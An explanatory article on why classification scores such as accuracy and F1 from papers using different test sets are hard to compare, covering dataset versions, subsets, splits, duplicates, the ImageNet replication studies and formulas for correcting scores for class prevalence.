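# Comparing benchmark scores from studies that used different datasets, and what shared test sets change

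## What a reported score measures

In machine learning, a score such as accuracy or F1 summarizes in one number how well a system did on a particular set of examples. Researchers compute it by running the finished system on examples whose right answers they already have and counting how often the system's answers match. Besides the method, the score depends on the test set, the cut-off for a positive answer and even the software that computed it, as Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) point out in *Performance metrics in machine learning*. A new paper usually compares its score with those in earlier papers, and readers take the higher number as a sign of the better method, as if the score depended on the method alone.

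Accuracy and F1 are scores for classification, the task of sorting examples into classes. For example, developers building a detector to sort fraudulent messages from legitimate ones start with a collection of messages, each with a label, the answer recorded as correct. They divide the collection into three parts, a division called the split: one part for training the detector, one for tuning its settings, and one, the test set, for scoring the finished detector. From 10,000 messages, they might train on 7,000, tune on 1,500 and test on 1,500. Some researchers instead use cross-validation, in which they repeat the split so that every part takes a turn as the test set, then average the results.

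The test messages stay out of training because a detector could otherwise score well just by memorising them. Moritz Hardt writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that developers can do as they like with the training part ("Anything goes on the training set") and that the test set decides the ranking. A benchmark consists of a test set, a metric (the formula that turns the system's answers into a score) and rules for running the test.

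### From four counts to five scores

A detector can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. It can flag a fraudulent message, which is a true positive, or let a legitimate one through, a true negative. It can also flag a legitimate message (a false positive) or miss a fraudulent one (a false negative). "Positive" means only that a message belongs to the class the detector looks for, in this case fraud. Suppose that an invented paper, Paper A, tests a detector on 2,000 messages, half of them fraudulent, with these results:

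| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent message | 900 true positives (TP) | 100 false negatives (FN) | 1,000 |
| Legitimate message | 50 false positives (FP) | 950 true negatives (TN) | 1,000 |
| Total | 950 | 1,050 | 2,000 |

A test set's prevalence is the share of its examples that are positive, here 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%. The other standard scores are all calculated from the four counts in the middle of the table.

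| Score | What it is | Formula | Paper A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | share of all messages that the detector classifies correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 1,850 / 2,000 = 92.5% |
| Precision | share of flagged messages that are fraudulent | TP / (TP + FP) | 900 / 950 = 94.7% |
| Recall | share of fraudulent messages that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |
| False-positive rate | share of legitimate messages that the detector wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
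| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 1,800 / 1,950 = 0.92 |

Precision and recall are easy to mix up because both have the 900 caught frauds in the numerator. Precision divides them by the 950 flagged messages, and recall divides them by the 1,000 actual frauds. Precision matters to the analyst who has to review the flagged messages and wants to know how many are worth the time, while recall matters to the bank, which wants to know how many frauds got past. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) describes precision as an estimate of the probability that a message is fraudulent given that the detector flagged it, and recall as an estimate of the probability that the detector flags a message given that it is fraudulent. Medical papers often call recall "sensitivity", precision "positive predictive value", and one minus the false-positive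 rate "specificity".

Most detectors produce a number for each message, and the developers choose a threshold above which a message is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more legitimate messages, so the same detector can have many different combinations of precision and recall. Baygin and colleagues give a constructed example with 2,000 test cases, one in ten of them positive. With the threshold at 0.568, recall was 0.78, precision 0.70 and F1 0.74. With the threshold at 0.280, the same model had a recall of 0.95, a precision of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.52. A paper that reports F1 without the threshold therefore leaves out a choice that can affect the score more than the method does.

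F1 exists because precision and recall pull against each other and readers want one number. The harmonic mean of the two is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it stays close to the lower of its two inputs. A detector that flags very few messages, all of them correctly, might reach a precision of 1.0 with a recall of 0.1. The ordinary average would be a respectable 0.55, but F1 is only 0.18.

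The F1 formula does not include true negatives. In another example, Baygin and colleagues held true positives at 90 and false positives and false negatives at 10 each, while raising the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. Accuracy rose from 0.818 to 0.998, but F1 stayed at 0.900. F1 also depends on which class the researchers choose to call positive. For the same predictions on 1,000 cases, F1 was 0.727 with the rarer class as positive and 0.984 with the more common class as positive.

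With more than two classes, researchers also have to choose how to combine results across classes into one F1 score. Micro F1 pools the counts of all classes, and it equals accuracy when each example has exactly one label. Macro F1 gives every class equal weight, however small. Baygin and colleagues computed a micro F1 of 0.890 and a macro F1 of 0.707 from the same predictions on three classes, because the system did badly on the smallest class. Opitz found two formulas in use under the name "macro F1". One averages the F1 scores of the classes, while the other averages precision and recall across classes first and then combines them. The results can differ by as much as 0.5, so two F1 scores may not be comparable unless they were computed the same way.

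### Two papers that disagree

Suppose a second invented paper, Paper B, presents another fraud detector. Its test set has 20,000 messages, of which 5% are fraudulent. Both papers use the same formulas, and neither contains an arithmetic error.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the test set | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| Fraudulent messages | 1,000 (50%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| Accuracy | 92.5% | 94.8% |
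| F1 | 0.92 | 0.63 |

Paper B's detector scores 2.3 percentage points higher than Paper A's on accuracy but much lower on F1.

Metrics can disagree in this way even when everything else is the same. *Explainable Ensemble Boosting Framework for Chronic Disease Risk Prediction*, a 2026 study, ran five related algorithms under one procedure, and the model with the highest accuracy at predicting heart disease did not have the highest recall or F1. Because all the models were tested on the same patients, a reader can choose between them by deciding which kind of error matters more. A reader of Papers A and B cannot do that yet, because both the detectors and the messages differ, and the published scores alone do not show how much of either gap is due to the detectors and how much to the messages.

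### When two scores are comparable

Two scores can be compared fairly when they estimate the same quantity, so that only the system differs. A score is an estimate because a test set usually represents a larger body of data. For example, a fraud detector's score on 2,000 old messages is useful as a forecast of how well it will do on messages that have yet to arrive.

In its publication AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes two things that a single accuracy figure can measure. According to *New Report*, NIST's February 2026 announcement, benchmark accuracy is performance on the benchmark's fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a somewhat different result. Two systems can therefore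 differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Papers A and B fail the condition on either reading. As benchmark accuracies, 92.5% and 94.8% describe performance on two different sets of messages. As generalized accuracies they would be comparable if both test sets were random draws from the same stream of messages, but no single stream is half fraudulent and also 5% fraudulent. None of this makes either number wrong. Each may be a perfectly good answer to its own question. (Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, give the idea of "the same quantity" a formal definition, with the population, the handling of the data, the metric and the way of averaging as its parts.)

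Five things other than the system can differ between two papers:

- The data: the messages may come from different banks, countries or years, and some collections are harder than others.
- The prevalence: fraud makes up one message in two in Paper A and one in twenty in Paper B.
- The size: a score from a small test set owes more to luck, and a system with more training data has an advantage that its method did not earn.
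- The labels: one team may count a misleading sales offer as fraud where another does not, and both will have recorded some wrong answers.
- The test protocol: this is everything else about how the researchers ran the test, such as preprocessing, prompts, the number of attempts and the scoring code.

*Vision–Language Models in Ultrasound Imaging*, a 2026 review of 32 studies, does not rank the studies by their results. According to the review, a direct numerical comparison would need the same clinical target, dataset and split, reference standard (the source of the labels), unit of analysis, metric definition and, where one applies, decision threshold. Similarly, *Multi-Source Imaging and Machine Learning for Non-Destructive Quality Assessment*, a 2026 review of systems that grade root and tuber crops from images, notes that two studies reporting 98% accuracy are not directly comparable unless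 their datasets, class definitions and validation procedures are also comparable. The studies it covered rarely met those conditions. Only 4% used any public dataset, and the reviewers decided against pooling the published figures.

The most direct remedy is a shared test set, a fixed set of data on which many research groups score their systems. The size of the test set, its labels and the prevalence are then the same for every group, though groups may still train on different data or run the test differently. ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the annual contest based on it, in which systems sorted test photographs into 1,000 categories while the organisers kept the labels to themselves. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) presents a set of nine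 English sentence-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two questions mean the same thing, and a website that scores the answers researchers upload.

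## Checking whether two papers used the same test data

Two papers that name the same dataset may still have tested their systems on different examples. Publishers correct datasets and reissue them under the old name, and researchers drop examples, merge classes or make their own split. A reader can settle most cases by comparing six details, in this order:

| Check | What to find in each paper |
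|---|---|
| Name | Which dataset the authors used, where they got it and how many test examples it has |
| Version | The release number or date |
| Subset | Whether the authors scored every test example or only some |
| Split | Which part of the dataset they scored, and who made the split |
| Duplicates | Whether they removed test examples that also occur in the training data |
| Source and date | Where the examples came from, and from which years |

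The quickest check is to compare the number of test examples in each paper. If the numbers differ, the test sets differ, but equal numbers don't prove that the sets are the same. For example, two teams that each set aside a random fifth of the same 10,000 messages will both report a test set of 2,000, but on average only 400 messages will be in both.

### Name

SMOTE is a technique that helps a system learn a rare class by creating artificial examples of it. It places each new example at a random point on the line between a real example and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class. Researchers have proposed many variants since 2002 and have tested them mostly on small public tables of data. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) lists every dataset used in 73 papers from this field. After variant spellings of dataset names were merged, the list contained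 775 datasets, of which 552 (71%) occur in only one paper. The most widely used dataset, ecoli, appears in 29 papers. Many pairs of papers therefore have few datasets in common, or none.

Papers that use the same dataset name often use different data. For 192 of the datasets, at least two papers give a size, and for 90 of those the sizes differ. "Thyroid" has 7,200 examples in five papers and 720 in four, while "pima" has 768, 769, 635 or 590. Some authors said they had drawn a smaller sample, but a reader cannot tell that from the name. Authors also altered the data in 347 of the 1,756 uses that the review recorded, mostly by changing the classes or by removing examples of the rare class to make it rarer. For 109 of those 347, the paper omits information that another team would need to repeat the change. The reviewers favoured highly cited papers, but practice in the wider SMOTE literature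 is unlikely to be better, because they found less thorough evaluations in a random sample of it.

The opposite error is to count one source as several datasets. The 775 datasets come from only 491 sources. For example, researchers have made many two-class tasks from a single table of yeast proteins. Two of these, yeast4 and yeast-0-5-6-7-9_vs_4, use the same 51 examples of the rare class and differ only in their examples of the other class. A method that does well on both has passed much the same test twice. Intharah and colleagues also found that when a new method is compared with SMOTE on several tasks from one source, the margins between the two methods are more similar in size than chance would explain, though they call this analysis exploratory. They advise authors to report the number of sources next to the number of datasets.

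### Version

Each year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) sets texts for translation systems to translate, and its English–German test set from 2014 became a standard. It exists in two versions, as Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, points out. The organisers found problems during the evaluation and removed about 10% of the data, which left 2,737 sentences. Afterwards they corrected the problems and released a full set of 3,004. Many researchers did not know this and did not state which version they had used. Post wrote a scoring program, SacreBLEU, that downloads the test set itself and prints a line recording which version it used. (The line also records how the program processed the text, a separate influence on BLEU, the usual translation score.)

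A new version can also be harder than the old one. In QNLI, one of the nine GLUE tasks, a system reads a question and a sentence from Wikipedia and decides whether the sentence contains the answer. Wang and colleagues mention in a footnote that developers could solve the first release by treating it as an easier task. They released a corrected version under the same name. A QNLI score from before the correction may be higher than a later one just because the task was easier.

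In other cases a new version hardly changes the scores. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of difficult questions that experts in dozens of subjects wrote to test large language models. An early description of *Humanity's Last Exam* gives 3,000 questions, while the later paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), gives 2,500. The makers had removed errors that outside readers reported, along with questions that were easy to answer with a web search. Scale AI, one of the exam's makers, reports on its results page, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), that models scored about the same on both versions. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, likewise found that scores on its own knowledge test fell by only 2 points on average after it removed, revised and added questions. Both findings rest on scores for the same models before and after the change, and without such scores a reader cannot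 know whether a new version matters.

### Subset

HLE also shows what can go wrong when researchers use only part of a test set or a reworked selection from it. Its makers have issued HLE-Diamond, a refined version with 1,000 questions. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis reported HLE-Diamond scores of 68% for Claude Opus 5.5, 64% for GPT-6 Astra and 60% for Claude Fable 5.1. In November Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 on HLE itself, with tools. These figures don't show that Fable improved by 14 points in one update or overtook Opus 5.5 by six, because the questions differ and the 74.2% is a score with tools.

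The mix of questions alone can change a score by several points. Half of the questions in HLE-Diamond test reasoning and half test knowledge. Opus 5.5 scored 78% on reasoning and 58% on knowledge, which averages to 68%. GPT-6 Astra scored 78% and 50%, which averages to 64%. If 800 of the 1,000 questions had tested reasoning, and each model's accuracy on each type had stayed the same, the scores would have been 74.0% and 72.4%, and the gap would have shrunk from 4 points to 1.6.

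For any score that is a simple average over examples, such as accuracy, a short formula gives the effect of leaving some out. If the authors left out a share *s* of the test set,

score on the full set = (1 − *s*) × score on the examples kept + *s* × score on the examples left out.

When a tenth of the examples is missing and the system does 20 points worse on those, the full score is 2 points lower than the published one. The effect grows with the share removed and with how unusual the removed examples are. CritPt v2, a test of research-level physics, has 70 questions. Artificial Analysis uses only 40 of them, having dropped the 30 that seven leading models solved in all five attempts. On those 40, GPT-6 Astra scored 72%. A model that scored 72% on the hard questions and solved all 30 easy ones would score 84% on the full set:

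(40/70) × 72% + (30/70) × 100% = 84%.

Names often indicate a subset, as "Diamond" and "hard subset" do here. Artificial Analysis also runs HLE-MultiChoice, which keeps only the exam's text-only multiple-choice questions and lets the model decline to answer. If a secondhand report shortens any of these names to "HLE", readers lose the one sign that the scores come from different tests.

### Split

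Two teams that used the same version of a dataset may still have scored their models on different parts of it. Most researchers both developed and tested their ImageNet models on the validation set, which the organisers meant for tuning, so "ImageNet accuracy" in most papers is accuracy on that set. GLUE also has a tuning part, called the development set, and researchers can score systems on it without using the GLUE website.

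The parts of a dataset may differ in difficulty too. In WNLI, the smallest GLUE task, a system decides whether one sentence follows from another. Some sentences in the development set also occur in the training set but with the opposite answer, so a system that has memorised its training examples will get those wrong and its development score will be misleadingly low. The test set has new examples from fiction, and for 65% of them the right answer is "does not follow". Another task, MNLI, has two test sections. The "matched" section draws on the same kinds of text as the training data and the "mismatched" section draws on different kinds, so a score reported only as "MNLI accuracy" is ambiguous.

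Small datasets often have no official split, so each team makes its own. Even when there is one, users may lose track of it. Intharah and colleagues describe a paper that counts Satimage (6,435 examples) and Statlandsat (4,435) as two of its twenty datasets, but Statlandsat is the same satellite data as Satimage with the official test part removed.

A table in a single paper can also mix scores from different splits, since authors sometimes copy the scores of older methods instead of running them again. The SMOTE reviewers found six columns of results in a 2021 paper that are identical to those in a 2018 paper by another group. The later authors say that they used the same datasets but not that they copied the results. If they split the data differently for their own method, its scores are not comparable with the copied ones, and readers would have no way to notice.

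### Duplicates

Some test examples are copies or near copies of training examples, and a paper that keeps them will tend to report a higher score than one that removes them. This happens with fraud messages because criminals send the same text to thousands of people. Paper A's detector classified 1,850 of its 2,000 test messages correctly, or 92.5%. Suppose that 500 of the test messages also appeared in the training data and that the detector classified all 500 correctly. It would then have classified 1,350 of the other 1,500 correctly, or 90.0%. That 2.5-point difference is slightly larger than the 2.3-point difference in accuracy between Papers A and B.

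Near-copies can also come from the researchers' own procedure. If a team applies SMOTE to the whole dataset before splitting it, the model will train on artificial points that lie between real examples, and some of those real examples will be in the test set. Intharah and colleagues estimate from a random sample of published applications that 37% of the studies that use SMOTE apply it before splitting. The results of such a study look normal, so a reader has to check the methods section for the order of the steps.

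Shared test sets can have duplicates too, as the scanned-document collection RVL-CDIP does. Removing them makes scores more accurate but creates a new subset, so a score on the cleaned test set is comparable only with other scores on it.

### Source and date

If two papers used different datasets for the same task, the next thing to check is how similar the datasets are. Photograph datasets tend to be less alike than they look. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, trained a classifier to identify which of 12 image datasets a picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for random guessing. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the experiment with a modern neural network and three much larger and more varied datasets. Their network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Each dataset evidently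 has distinctive patterns that a system can learn, and a system that has learned one dataset's patterns may do worse on another.

Collection dates matter because the things that the data records change over time. Cars and mobile phones in photographs from the late 2000s, when researchers assembled ImageNet, look different from today's. The fraud messages in two test sets might differ in the same way if one team collected its messages before a new payment service became popular and the other collected them afterwards.

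In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested whether two test sets are interchangeable if they come from the same source and period and their makers followed the same procedure. They built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small pictures in ten classes.

### Rebuilding two test sets

For CIFAR-10, the team went back to Tiny Images, the larger collection its images came from, and matched the keywords behind each class. Paid students had labelled the original images, so two graduate students on the team labelled the new ones. The team produced 2,000 new test images.

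For ImageNet, they searched the photo site Flickr, as the original team had, and kept only photos uploaded in a similar period. They then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which the original team had also used. Each worker saw a grid of 48 pictures and selected those that showed a given object, such as a goldfish. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. A picture with a low selection frequency is probably confusing or mislabeled.

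The grids included some original ImageNet pictures, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for those too. For each of the 1,000 classes, they chose ten new pictures whose selection frequencies followed the same distribution as those of the original pictures. If 40% of the original goldfish pictures had a frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new ones did too.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, with accuracy falling by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The team equates the ImageNet drop with about five years of progress in the field.

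| Benchmark and model | Original test set | New test set | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (2012) | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

To find the cause, Recht and colleagues broke the drop into three parts. They did this for error rates, but it works the same way for accuracy. Write *S* for the original test set and *S′* for the new one, and *D* and *D′* for the wider populations of pictures that the two represent. Then

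acc(*S*) − acc(*S′*) = [acc(*S*) − acc(*D*)] + [acc(*D*) − acc(*D′*)] + [acc(*D′*) − acc(*S′*)].

The first bracket is the adaptivity gap. Researchers had tuned their models against the original test set for years, so the models might do better on those pictures than on similar ones. The second is the distribution gap, which arises if the new pictures are harder on average. The third is sampling error, which comes from chance in which pictures were selected for the new test set.

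Luck is the easiest to rule out. With 10,000 pictures, the 95% confidence interval for a model's accuracy is at most about one point either way, far less than 11. The adaptivity gap was the conventional suspect, and the team tested for it by comparing older and newer models. Newer models had benefited from more years of tuning, so if tuning were the cause, much of their lead should have vanished on fresh pictures. Instead, their lead grew. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

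new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

On ImageNet, each extra point on the original test set corresponded to 1.11 extra points on the new one. On CIFAR-10, the figure was 1.69. The order of the models hardly changed. The best ImageNet model fell to third place and the fourth rose to first, while AlexNet was 64th on both test sets. These results left the distribution gap as the leading explanation. As the team acknowledges, they do not rule out every form of over-tuning, because a form that lowered every model's new score by the same number of points would not affect the slope or the order.

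The line can be used to compare scores from papers that used different test sets. Suppose one paper reports 76% on the original ImageNet test set and another reports 70% on the new one. According to the line, a model with 70% on the new set would have scored about 81% on the original, so the second paper's model is probably better despite its lower published score. This conversion is possible only because Recht and colleagues ran the same models on both test sets, which nobody has done for most pairs of datasets.

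The team then showed how much the choice of pictures matters by making two more test sets from the same pool of Flickr photographs. One contained pictures that at least 70% of workers had selected, and the other contained the pictures selected most often in each class.

| New ImageNet test set | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original | 0.73 | −11.8 |
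| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| Most often selected pictures | 0.93 | +2.1 |

On the set with the easiest pictures, accuracy returned to slightly above the old scores. The team had checked all three sets by hand and removed wrong labels, so the labels in the hardest set were as correct as those in the easiest. Yet average accuracy differed by 14 points between those two sets, about the same as the gap between the best and worst neural networks that came after AlexNet.

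### Why the matched pictures were harder

The workers had selected the original pictures at an average rate of 0.71 and those in the matched set at 0.73, so the matched set should have been slightly easier, but accuracy on it was 12 points lower. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching itself.

Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people in general would select a picture, so a poor picture can be selected often by chance. A picture that was selected often is more likely to be a poor one if it came from the new pool, which still had many poor pictures, than if it came from the original ImageNet set, which had already passed a quality filter.

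An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every picture is either clear, in which case 90% of people would select it, or unclear, in which case 50% would. Clear pictures make up 80% of ImageNet but only 30% of the new pool. Take one picture from each, both selected by exactly eight of ten workers, so that their measured selection rates are the same. By Bayes' rule, the ImageNet picture has a 95% chance of being clear, and the other has a 65% chance. If thousands of people judged both pictures, the expected share selecting each would be about 88% for the ImageNet picture but only 76% for the other.

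In a simplified model of their own, Engstrom and colleagues worked out what such matching does to a whole dataset. With *n* workers per picture, the new test set is a blend in which a share

*n* / (*n* + α + β)

follows the ImageNet distribution and the rest follows that of the unfiltered pool. The constants α and β describe how selection frequencies vary in the pool. With their illustrative value of 2 for each, ten workers give a blend that is 71% ImageNet and 29% pool, and 40 workers raise the ImageNet share to 91%. No finite number of workers removes the bias entirely.

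This was hard to see in the original data because the same ten judgements were used both to choose the pictures and to check the match. Engstrom and colleagues compare it to flipping fair coins ten times each and keeping those that landed heads every time. The kept coins look biased until they are flipped again. So they collected new judgements from 40 workers per picture. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, so the new set was harder. Both figures are higher than in the first study, partly because the team screened its workers more strictly. They also reran the matching on the first study's raw data with five workers per picture instead of ten, and the drop in accuracy grew from 12 points to 14, as their explanation predicts.

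Finally, they estimated how models would have scored if the match had been exact. Reweighting the pictures by the new selection frequencies cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Some bias remained, because even 40 workers give an imperfect measure. A standard statistical correction reduced the drop to 4.6 points, and a fuller model of the noise reduced it to 3.6, give or take 1.5.

The two studies largely agree that the drop came mainly from the new pictures being harder, and the second explains how they came to be harder despite careful matching. Over-tuning and small differences in the pictures that selection frequency does not capture could each still account for some of the remaining 3.6 points. Even 3.6 points is a lot when comparing scores from different papers. On the original ImageNet test set, only 1.2 points separate the models ranked 21st and 30th.

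## Correcting for how common the positive class is

Precision, F1 and accuracy all change with prevalence, even when a system classifies positive and negative messages as well as before. A reader can often correct for prevalence with a few lines of arithmetic, but has no simple way to correct for harder examples.

Write π for prevalence, *R* for recall and *F* for the false-positive rate. In a test set of *N* messages, π*N* are positive, and the system flags a share *R* of them, which gives π*RN* true positives. The other (1 − π)*N* messages are negative, and the system flags a share *F* of those, which gives (1 − π)*FN* false positives. When the true positives are divided by all the flagged messages, *N* cancels, which leaves

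precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*).

Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, derive the same formula from Bayes' rule. Recall depends only on the positive messages and the false-positive rate only on the negative ones, so neither changes when a team adds more legitimate messages of the same kind. Precision falls, because the system now has more legitimate messages to flag by mistake. The matching formula for accuracy is

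accuracy = π*R* + (1 − π)(1 − *F*).

### The answer to Papers A and B

Suppose that Paper B's appendix gives its four counts:

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent message | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Legitimate message | 950 | 18,050 | 19,000 |

Recall is 900/1,000, or 90%, and the false-positive rate is 950/19,000, or 5%. Paper A's detector has the same two rates, so the detectors perform identically. Their published scores differ because Paper A has one legitimate message for every fraudulent one and Paper B has 19. The formulas give the scores of such a detector at any prevalence:

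| Prevalence | Precision | F1 | Accuracy | Accuracy of a system that never flags anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Paper A) | 0.947 | 0.923 | 92.5% | 50% |
| 5% (Paper B) | 0.486 | 0.632 | 94.75% | 95% |
| 1% | 0.154 | 0.263 | 94.95% | 99% |

At 1% prevalence, 11 of every 13 flags are false alarms, yet the detector's accuracy is higher than in either paper. A system that never flags anything catches no fraud, but it is still more accurate than the detector at 5% and 1% prevalence. Brabec and Machlica (2018), in *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, report finding several papers whose proposed method was less accurate than such a system. They also cite a review of 517 papers on data with a rare class, 201 of which used accuracy as a metric.

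Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the precision formula on real data. Their detector looks for economic announcements in the price of a stock-index future by flagging sudden large moves. Official calendars show when the announcements really took place, so the team could check every flag. They ran the same detector on three sets of candidate dates:

| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
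|---|---|---|
| Meetings of the US Federal Reserve | 100% | 1.00 |
| First Fridays of the month (jobs figures) | 82% | 0.91 |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month (inflation figures) | 10.5% | 0.18 |

The formula gives a precision of 0.177 on the third set, close to the measured 0.183. Averaging the precisions from the first two sets gives 0.955, about five times too high. This detector had a false-positive rate of about 36%, but its precision on the first set was perfect because every candidate there was real, so the detector could not raise a false alarm.

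### Which scores move with prevalence

Papers A and B show which metrics a reader can compare directly when only the class mix differs:

| Metric | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| False-positive rate | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Macro recall, or balanced accuracy (average recall of the two classes) | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| Accuracy | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Precision | 0.947 | 0.486 |
| F1 | 0.923 | 0.632 |
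| Macro precision (average precision of the two classes) | 0.926 | 0.740 |
| Macro F1 (average F1 of the two classes) | 0.925 | 0.802 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (correlation between predictions and labels) | 0.851 | 0.639 |

When classes differ in size, authors often choose a macro average because they believe it treats all classes equally. Opitz shows that this is true of macro recall but not of macro precision or macro F1. With *n* classes, a change in the class mix alone can shift macro precision by almost 1 − 1/*n*, which is half the scale for two classes. Opitz proposes reweighting the results as if every class were equally common before computing the average.

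Metrics that summarise a system's performance over all thresholds also differ in whether they depend on prevalence. ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Average precision is the average of the system's precision values as the threshold falls and recall rises. Baygin and colleagues computed both for 100 positive and 100 negative examples, then repeated every negative 99 times to bring prevalence down to 1%. ROC-AUC was 0.866 in both sets, while average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354. The lower figure is still far better than chance, since a random ordering would average 0.512 in the first set and 0.011 in the second.

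The same problem can arise within a single paper that reports scores for several groups of examples. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (Gupta, 2026) tests programs that decide from two company names whether one company belongs to the other's corporate family. The correct answer is yes for 97.3% of the name pairs in one group and 10.2% in another. A program that always answered yes would have an F1 of 0.986 in the first group and 0.185 in the second, so Gupta reports recall for each group but precision only for all groups together.

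Prevalence can also change which of two systems has the higher F1. Suppose a more cautious detector than Paper A's catches 60% of fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of legitimate messages. At 50% prevalence, its F1 is 0.75, compared with 0.92 for Paper A's detector. At 5% prevalence, the cautious detector leads by 0.71 to 0.63, and at 1% by 0.57 to 0.26. Brabec and colleagues point out that authors could exploit this by choosing a prevalence that favors their own method. They recommend plotting F1 against prevalence instead of reporting one value.

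Precision never changes order in this way. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by π*R* gives

precision = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (*F*/*R*)),

so at any given prevalence the system with the higher ratio of *R* to *F* has the higher precision. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that detect fabricated citations, shows how low precision can be when the ratio is small. If 2% of references are fabricated, only 4.0% of those that GPT-5.1 flags really are. Working backwards through the formula, the model flagged fabricated references only about twice as often as genuine ones.

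When positives are rare, a low false-positive rate matters more than a slightly higher recall. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images. If 1% of images are AI-generated, one detector used alone has a precision of 0.57, while an ensemble of several detectors has a precision of 0.13, because the ensemble's false-positive rate is 9.4 times as high. The single detector is therefore the better practical choice at that rate, the reverse of the practical reading of the paper's main results.

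### Restating a published score

To compare two papers at the same prevalence, a reader recovers *R* and *F* from each paper's published numbers, chooses a reference prevalence and puts all three into the formula. If a paper prints its four counts, *R* and *F* follow directly. Otherwise, a reader who knows the prevalence needs one of these combinations:

| The paper reports | How to get *F* |
|---|---|
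| Recall and specificity | 1 − specificity |
| Recall and precision *P* | *R* × π/(1 − π) × (1 − *P*)/*P* |
| Recall and accuracy | 1 − (accuracy − π*R*)/(1 − π) |
| F1 and accuracy | Compute *t* = F1 × (1 − accuracy) / (2 × (1 − F1)), the true positives as a share of all examples. Then *R* = *t*/π and *F* = (1 − accuracy − π + *t*)/(1 − π) |

We could have used the last row to find *R* and *F* without Paper B's appendix. With an accuracy of 0.9475, an F1 of 0.6316 and a prevalence of 0.05, *t* is 0.045, so *R* is 0.90 and *F* is 0.05.

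Rounding can make the calculation too imprecise to use. Paper B's published scores, 94.8% and 0.63, still place *R* between 0.86 and 0.91 and *F* between 4.7% and 5.1%. But Paper A's, 92.5% and 0.92, fit any *F* from 0 to 8%, so its restated precision at 5% prevalence could be anywhere from 0.37 to 1. That range is too wide to be useful, and the reader needs Paper A's counts. Baygin and colleagues give a similar example with 100 positive and 900 negative cases. Nine sets of counts fit an accuracy of 0.89, a recall of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, but only one fits when the same scores are given to four decimals.

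These formulas also assume that all the scores come from one set of counts. Scores averaged over cross-validation rounds satisfy them only approximately.

The best reference prevalence is the one the reader expects in use. A bank that expects 1% of its messages to be fraudulent should compare detectors at 1%, whatever prevalence the papers used. If the reader has no use in mind, trying several values is safer, because the detectors' ranking by F1 may change from one to another.

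### Calibrated precision and calibrated F1

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, turned this correction into a pair of metrics. They work at the payments company Worldline, where the share of fraudulent transactions changes over time and takes the scores of an unchanged detector with it. Calibrated precision is the precision that a system would have at a chosen reference prevalence π₀. To compute it, multiply the number of false positives by

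*k* = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π)),

and leave the other counts alone:

calibrated precision = TP / (TP + *k* × FP)

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + *k* × FP + FN).

Restating Paper A's scores for a test set with 5% positives gives *k* = (0.5 × 0.95)/(0.05 × 0.5) = 19. Multiplying its 50 false positives by 19 gives 950, the same number as in Paper B. Its precision then becomes 0.486 and its F1 becomes 0.632, both equal to Paper B's.

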